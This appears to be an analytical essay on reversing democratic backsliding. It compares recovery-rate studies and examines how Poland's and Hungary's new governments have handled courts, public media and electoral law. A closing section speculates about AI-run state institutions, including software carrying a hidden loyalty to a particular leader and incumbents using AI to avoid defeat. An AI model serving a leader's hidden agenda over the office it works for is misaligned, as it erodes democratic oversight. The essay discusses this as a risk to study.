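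They found 98 reversals, or 48 per cent of all completed declines. Since the mid-1990s, the figure was 32 out of 46, or 70 per cent. The published article, *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), raises these rates to 52 and 73 per cent and reports that 90 per cent of reversals restored or improved on the country's earlier level of democracy.

The recent rate leaves out 40 declines that were still under way at the end of 2022. Declines that are reversed quickly also finish quickly, so the finished cases probably include too many successes. If none of the 40 were reversed, the recent rate would drop to 32 out of 86, or 37 per cent. Many of the countries were autocracies to begin with. V-Dem's *U-turns* reports that, of the declines since 1994 that began in democracies, 42 per cent ended in a return to democracy after a breakdown. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that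 broke down had regained its former level of democracy after a decline of more than ten years. Viktor Orbán governed for 16 years, so a full recovery in Hungary would be almost without precedent.

*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) tracks the countries for five years after their return to democracy. It counts a recovery as lasting if the index does not fall by more than 0.05 in that time. By their figures, 82 per cent of the recoveries before 1994 lasted, but only two since then have, those in Mali and Malawi, and both countries had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. In an interview with WBAA (2026), Cheeseman summed up the finding as nine failures in ten.

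That rate is inexact. Bianchi and colleagues count 21 recoveries since 1994, but their percentage matches a total of 19. Five of the 21 also ended in 2022, too recently for a five-year test. Without those five, two out of 16 lasted, or about one in eight, which doesn't change their main point.

The same data support both findings because the two papers cover different stretches of time and use different thresholds. Suppose a country's score falls from 0.70 to 0.45, climbs back to 0.68, and slips to 0.62 three years later. Nord and colleagues would record a successful reversal, because 0.68 is within 0.1 of the starting point. Bianchi and colleagues would record a failure, because the later drop of 0.06 exceeds their limit, though it is too small for V-Dem to count as a new decline. The failures they count therefore range from modest slippage to military coups. Nord and colleagues treat Zambia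 as a model recovery that began with Hakainde Hichilema's election victory in 2021, while Bianchi and colleagues note that his government has since stopped opposition parties from organising. Somer and McCoy use a stricter standard still, and find that only four of 25 countries with backsliding since 1990 have reversed the decline.

A recovery may fade because the new government cannot remove what it inherited, or because it finds the inherited powers too useful to give up. Sri Lanka illustrates both. Maithripala Sirisena beat President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015 after promising to limit the presidency, but Rajapaksa's loyalists still filled many institutions and could obstruct reform. In 2018 Sirisena dismissed the prime minister and gave the job to Rajapaksa, setting off a constitutional crisis.

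### Poland after 2023

Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 with 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. If every member voted, it would need 276 votes to override a presidential veto and 307 to amend the constitution. Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, was president until August 2025. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, also had the party's support, and his term runs until 2030, past the parliamentary election due in 2027. Social Europe calls the government's task "almost impossible".

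The Constitutional Tribunal is the clearest case. The coalition passed two bills to rebuild it, and Duda sent them to the Tribunal itself for review. The government has responded by refusing to publish the Tribunal's rulings. This limits the harm a captured court can do, but leaves Poland without a constitutional court that both sides accept.

The government had more success with public media, though its method was disputed. Law and Justice had given a council dominated by its own people the power to appoint managers, and Duda would probably have vetoed a new law. So the culture minister dismissed the managers himself, relying on the state's rights as sole shareholder of the broadcasting companies. When Duda vetoed the companies' funding, the minister put them into liquidation, which let them continue operating under managers he had chosen. State television stopped campaigning for Law and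 Justice, but a later government could use the same method to take control of it again.

"Almost impossible" is a little too strong, because the coalition could quickly change what a minister controls, and prosecutors could open the Pegasus files. But most changes that needed a new law have stalled.

### Hungary after April 2026

Péter Magyar's party Tisza governs without a coalition partner and has eight more seats than it needs to amend the constitution. A Hungarian president can send a bill back to parliament once or refer it to the Constitutional Court, but cannot veto it permanently. OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) finds that Tisza's majority and high public trust let the government move quickly.

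Hungary's new government began by amending Fidesz's constitution, which it had to do before it could abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office in June. It also plans to replace the constitution and hold a referendum, but had done neither by the end of November.

Removing the president, Tamás Sulyok, is more contentious. Parliament elected him in 2024 for five years, and he previously led the Constitutional Court under Fidesz. In his victory speech, Magyar called on Sulyok to appoint the new government and then resign. He also called on the heads of the supreme court, the Constitutional Court, the prosecution service and the Media Council to resign. Hungary's constitution lets two thirds of parliament impeach a president, but the Constitutional Court decides the case, and Fidesz chose its judges. A two-thirds majority can also end an official's term by amending the constitution, which requires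 no one else's consent.

Fidesz had already set a precedent. In 2011 it renamed the supreme court and used the change to end the term of the court's president, András Baka, three and a half years early. Baka had criticised Fidesz's judicial reforms. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that Hungary had violated his freedom of expression and his right to go to court. The cases are not equivalent, because a head of state has a more political role than a judge, but both raise the question of how much protection a fixed term gives if a large enough majority can cut it short.

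Tisza also promised to limit prime ministers to two terms, or eight years. If past service counts, the limit bars Orbán, who has governed for 20 years in all, while Magyar could stay until 2034. If it doesn't, each man could serve another eight years. Origo's *Megszólalt a Fidesz az Országgyűlési korlátozásokról* (2026) reports that Fidesz complained in November that the government had also restricted the mandates of opposition deputies. Any limit that counts earlier terms will affect Fidesz more at first, because Tisza had no deputies before 2026.

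Magyar proposed in April that state television and radio stop broadcasting news until they could report impartially. A committee that included all the parties in parliament would then make sure the opposition received adequate airtime. Suspending the news would stop the old propaganda, but the lasting effect depends on whether the government shares the power to appoint the next managers.

Tisza's proposals of 17 November for parliament's rules matter less, but they are specific enough to judge. 444's *Rövidítené a parlamenti felszólalásokat és demokratikusabbá tenné a Mentelmi Bizottság működését* (2026) reports that the opposition would get half the speaking time in debates with a time limit, although it has only 29 per cent of the seats. The proposals would also lower the maximum fines for deputies. But if three members of a party group abused the right to answer personal attacks at one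 sitting, the chair could take that right from the whole group for a month. Világgazdaság's *Eddig bírták* (2026), a hostile commentary, adds that party groups could speak before the day's agenda only once a week, while the prime minister, his ministers and the president could still do so at every sitting. If parliament adopts the rules, they will take effect in February 2027. Fidesz says Tisza is building a one-party system. The opposition's extra debating time counts against that claim, but Fidesz's complaint about the prime minister's privilege is fair.

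### The electoral law

The most important reform, a change to the electoral system, is still a plan. In July, Tisza's deputy group leader, Márton Melléthei-Barna, said the party wanted a system in which no party was likely to win two thirds of the seats. Fidesz had governed with such a majority for 14 years in all, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). Tüske's *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat* (2026) reported that the electoral law was then planned to follow the new constitution, within 18 months to two years.

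Infostart's *Új választási szabályokról beszélt a Tisza Párt frakcióvezető-helyettese* (2026) reports that by late November he was saying the bill need not wait for the constitution or the referendum. Tisza had not yet introduced the bill. He wants to abolish winner compensation, make the election commission more independent, and replace postal voting for Hungarians abroad with in-person voting at offices there.

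Abolishing winner compensation would not stop a party from winning two thirds of the seats with about half the vote, since Tisza would have done so without it in 2026. Most of the winner's extra seats come from the 106 single-member districts. If all 199 seats had followed the national vote, Tisza's 53 per cent would have given it about 106 seats, a majority but 27 short of two thirds. Ending postal voting would mainly affect Fidesz, because postal voters overwhelmingly back it. Melléthei-Barna says there was too much abuse to repair the postal system. But if the new voting offices are few and far away, the change would also keep many legitimate Fidesz voters from voting.

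A more proportional system would make two-thirds majorities nearly unattainable, so if Tisza first rewrote the laws that need such a majority to change, its versions would bind every later government until rival parties agreed to change them. Melléthei-Barna accepts this, and wants to review the list of such laws so that a smaller majority can govern. The electoral law and the shorter list need to come together, because the electoral law alone would entrench Tisza's policies, and the shorter list alone would leave the next party to win a landslide with even fewer limits.

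### Repairing a constitution with the powers that damaged it

A new government that follows the rules it inherits may leave its predecessor's appointees in charge for years. Voters then see few results and may bring the old party back. A government that overrides the rules can act faster, but it weakens respect for them and shows its opponents how to do the same. Bianchi and colleagues treat this as a choice between acting slowly within the law and acting quickly outside it, which describes Poland well. Hungary is different because Tisza can do almost anything lawfully, and its difficulty is that Fidesz made most of its changes lawfully too.

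Critics start from that resemblance. Sadurski (2026) points out in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that the 2026 result is nearly a mirror image of 2022, with the parties reversed, and that Magyar has chosen to "fight fire with fire". Orbán also claimed that a landslide in seats gave him a mandate to remake the state. If that was a bad argument with 53 per cent of the vote in 2010, it is no better with the same share in 2026. Fruzsina Gárdos-Orosz, a justice ministry official, told the November conference that only self-restraint can now check a two-thirds majority. Sirisena's presidency showed that good intentions are a poor safeguard, and a party's intentions can change with its poll ratings.

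The government's defenders answer that restraint would reward Fidesz for entrenching itself. Fidesz gave its appointees long terms so that they would stay in office after an election defeat, and leaving them there would let a party that voters rejected keep part of its power. The defenders can point to Tusk, who has enough votes to govern but not enough to undo such entrenchment. Magyar also has a better claim to a mandate than Orbán had in 2010, because he campaigned on remaking the state and Orbán did not. Many Hungarians support the effort, although *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (Hanson, 2026) reports that analysts warn of a backlash.

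The defenders are right that treating every Fidesz appointment as untouchable would make the 2026 election much less meaningful. Their argument justifies removing people and rules that protect Fidesz from voters, but not letting Tisza alone choose their replacements.

One way to tell repair from new entrenchment is to ask what Fidesz could do if it won in 2030. A proportional electoral law passes this test easily, because it would keep Fidesz from changing the constitution alone. Removing a president does worse, since a later two-thirds majority could remove Tisza's choice in the same way. The removal is more defensible if electoral reform follows and makes such majorities rare, and much less defensible if the reform never comes. Appointing new heads of courts and broadcasters would pass if opposition parties had a real say in the choice, or if the appointees had no tie to Tisza. Germany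 recently wrote the size of its Constitutional Court and the judges' 12-year terms into its constitution, so changing them now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. This is also formal entrenchment, but government and opposition parties agreed on it, and it protects whichever of them is out of office.

A proportional election law would be much stronger evidence of repair if Tisza passed it while still far ahead in the polls, because it would be giving up a likely advantage. If Tisza falls behind, the law would protect it from a Fidesz landslide, so passing it then would be partly self-interest.

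### How AI-run institutions would pass to a successor

The new governments of Poland and Hungary struggled mostly with people their predecessors had appointed. If software did more of the state's work, some of that struggle might disappear. A minister could give new instructions to a tax office run largely by AI on the first day in office, and the software would have no patron or career to protect. By the third test, AI could therefore make some forms of entrenchment easier to reverse.

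This depends on who has the authority to change the instructions. An outgoing government could give control of a system to an agency whose head serves for nine years, or put the instructions in a law that parliament can amend only with a two-thirds majority. The software would then be as hard to redirect as Hungary's Media Council. It also depends on whether the system serves the office or a particular leader. A new minister who suspected a hidden loyalty might have to switch to another supplier's system. The switch would be quick if the contracts and records allowed a transfer, and slow if the old supplier controlled both.

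Software that immediately carries out a democratic successor's orders will do the same for whoever wins next. Officials who are slow to carry out orders hinder both good and bad governments, so a state without them would recover faster under a good government but also deteriorate faster under a bad one.

Dismissed staff are harder to restore. Suppose a ministry replaces 1,000 inspectors with AI, and each year retirements and new careers reduce the number who could return by 10 per cent. After one year 900 could come back, but after eight years only about 430 could, and their knowledge would be out of date. The new government would need the software to run the ministry, even if it distrusted the software. How serious this is depends on how long the previous government held power and whether it kept enough people who could do the work without AI.

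A new government may have reasons to keep its predecessor's data. A 1991 German law preserved the files of East Germany's former secret police and let people read what informants had reported about them. Deleting an AI system's political profiles would protect the people in them but could destroy the evidence of who had ordered the profiling. An independent archive could preserve that evidence without giving ministers access to it. But it could not recover copies that party officials had taken with them, and a defeated party with detailed profiles of millions of voters would have an advantage in the next campaign.

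Deleting the data may not remove it from models trained on it. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce passages from its training data, including people's names and telephone numbers. A new government can discard such a model and train another without the data. This is cheap for a small classifier but expensive for a large system that several ministries use. Copies of the old model outside the state's control would also remain.

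All of this assumes that the incumbent loses and leaves office. The chance that a country reverses an entrenchment is roughly L × R, where L is the chance of that happening and R is the chance that the next government then undoes the changes. Hern and Jacob's rates of defeat put L at 41 per cent in democracies and 16 per cent in autocracies. If R were 30 per cent without AI, the chance of reversal in a democracy would be about 12 per cent. If obedient software doubled R to 60 per cent, but the incumbent's use of AI cut L to the autocratic rate of 16 per cent, the chance would fall to just under 10 per cent. AI could therefore make reversal less likely, even if it made institutions easier to repair, by helping incumbents avoid defeat.
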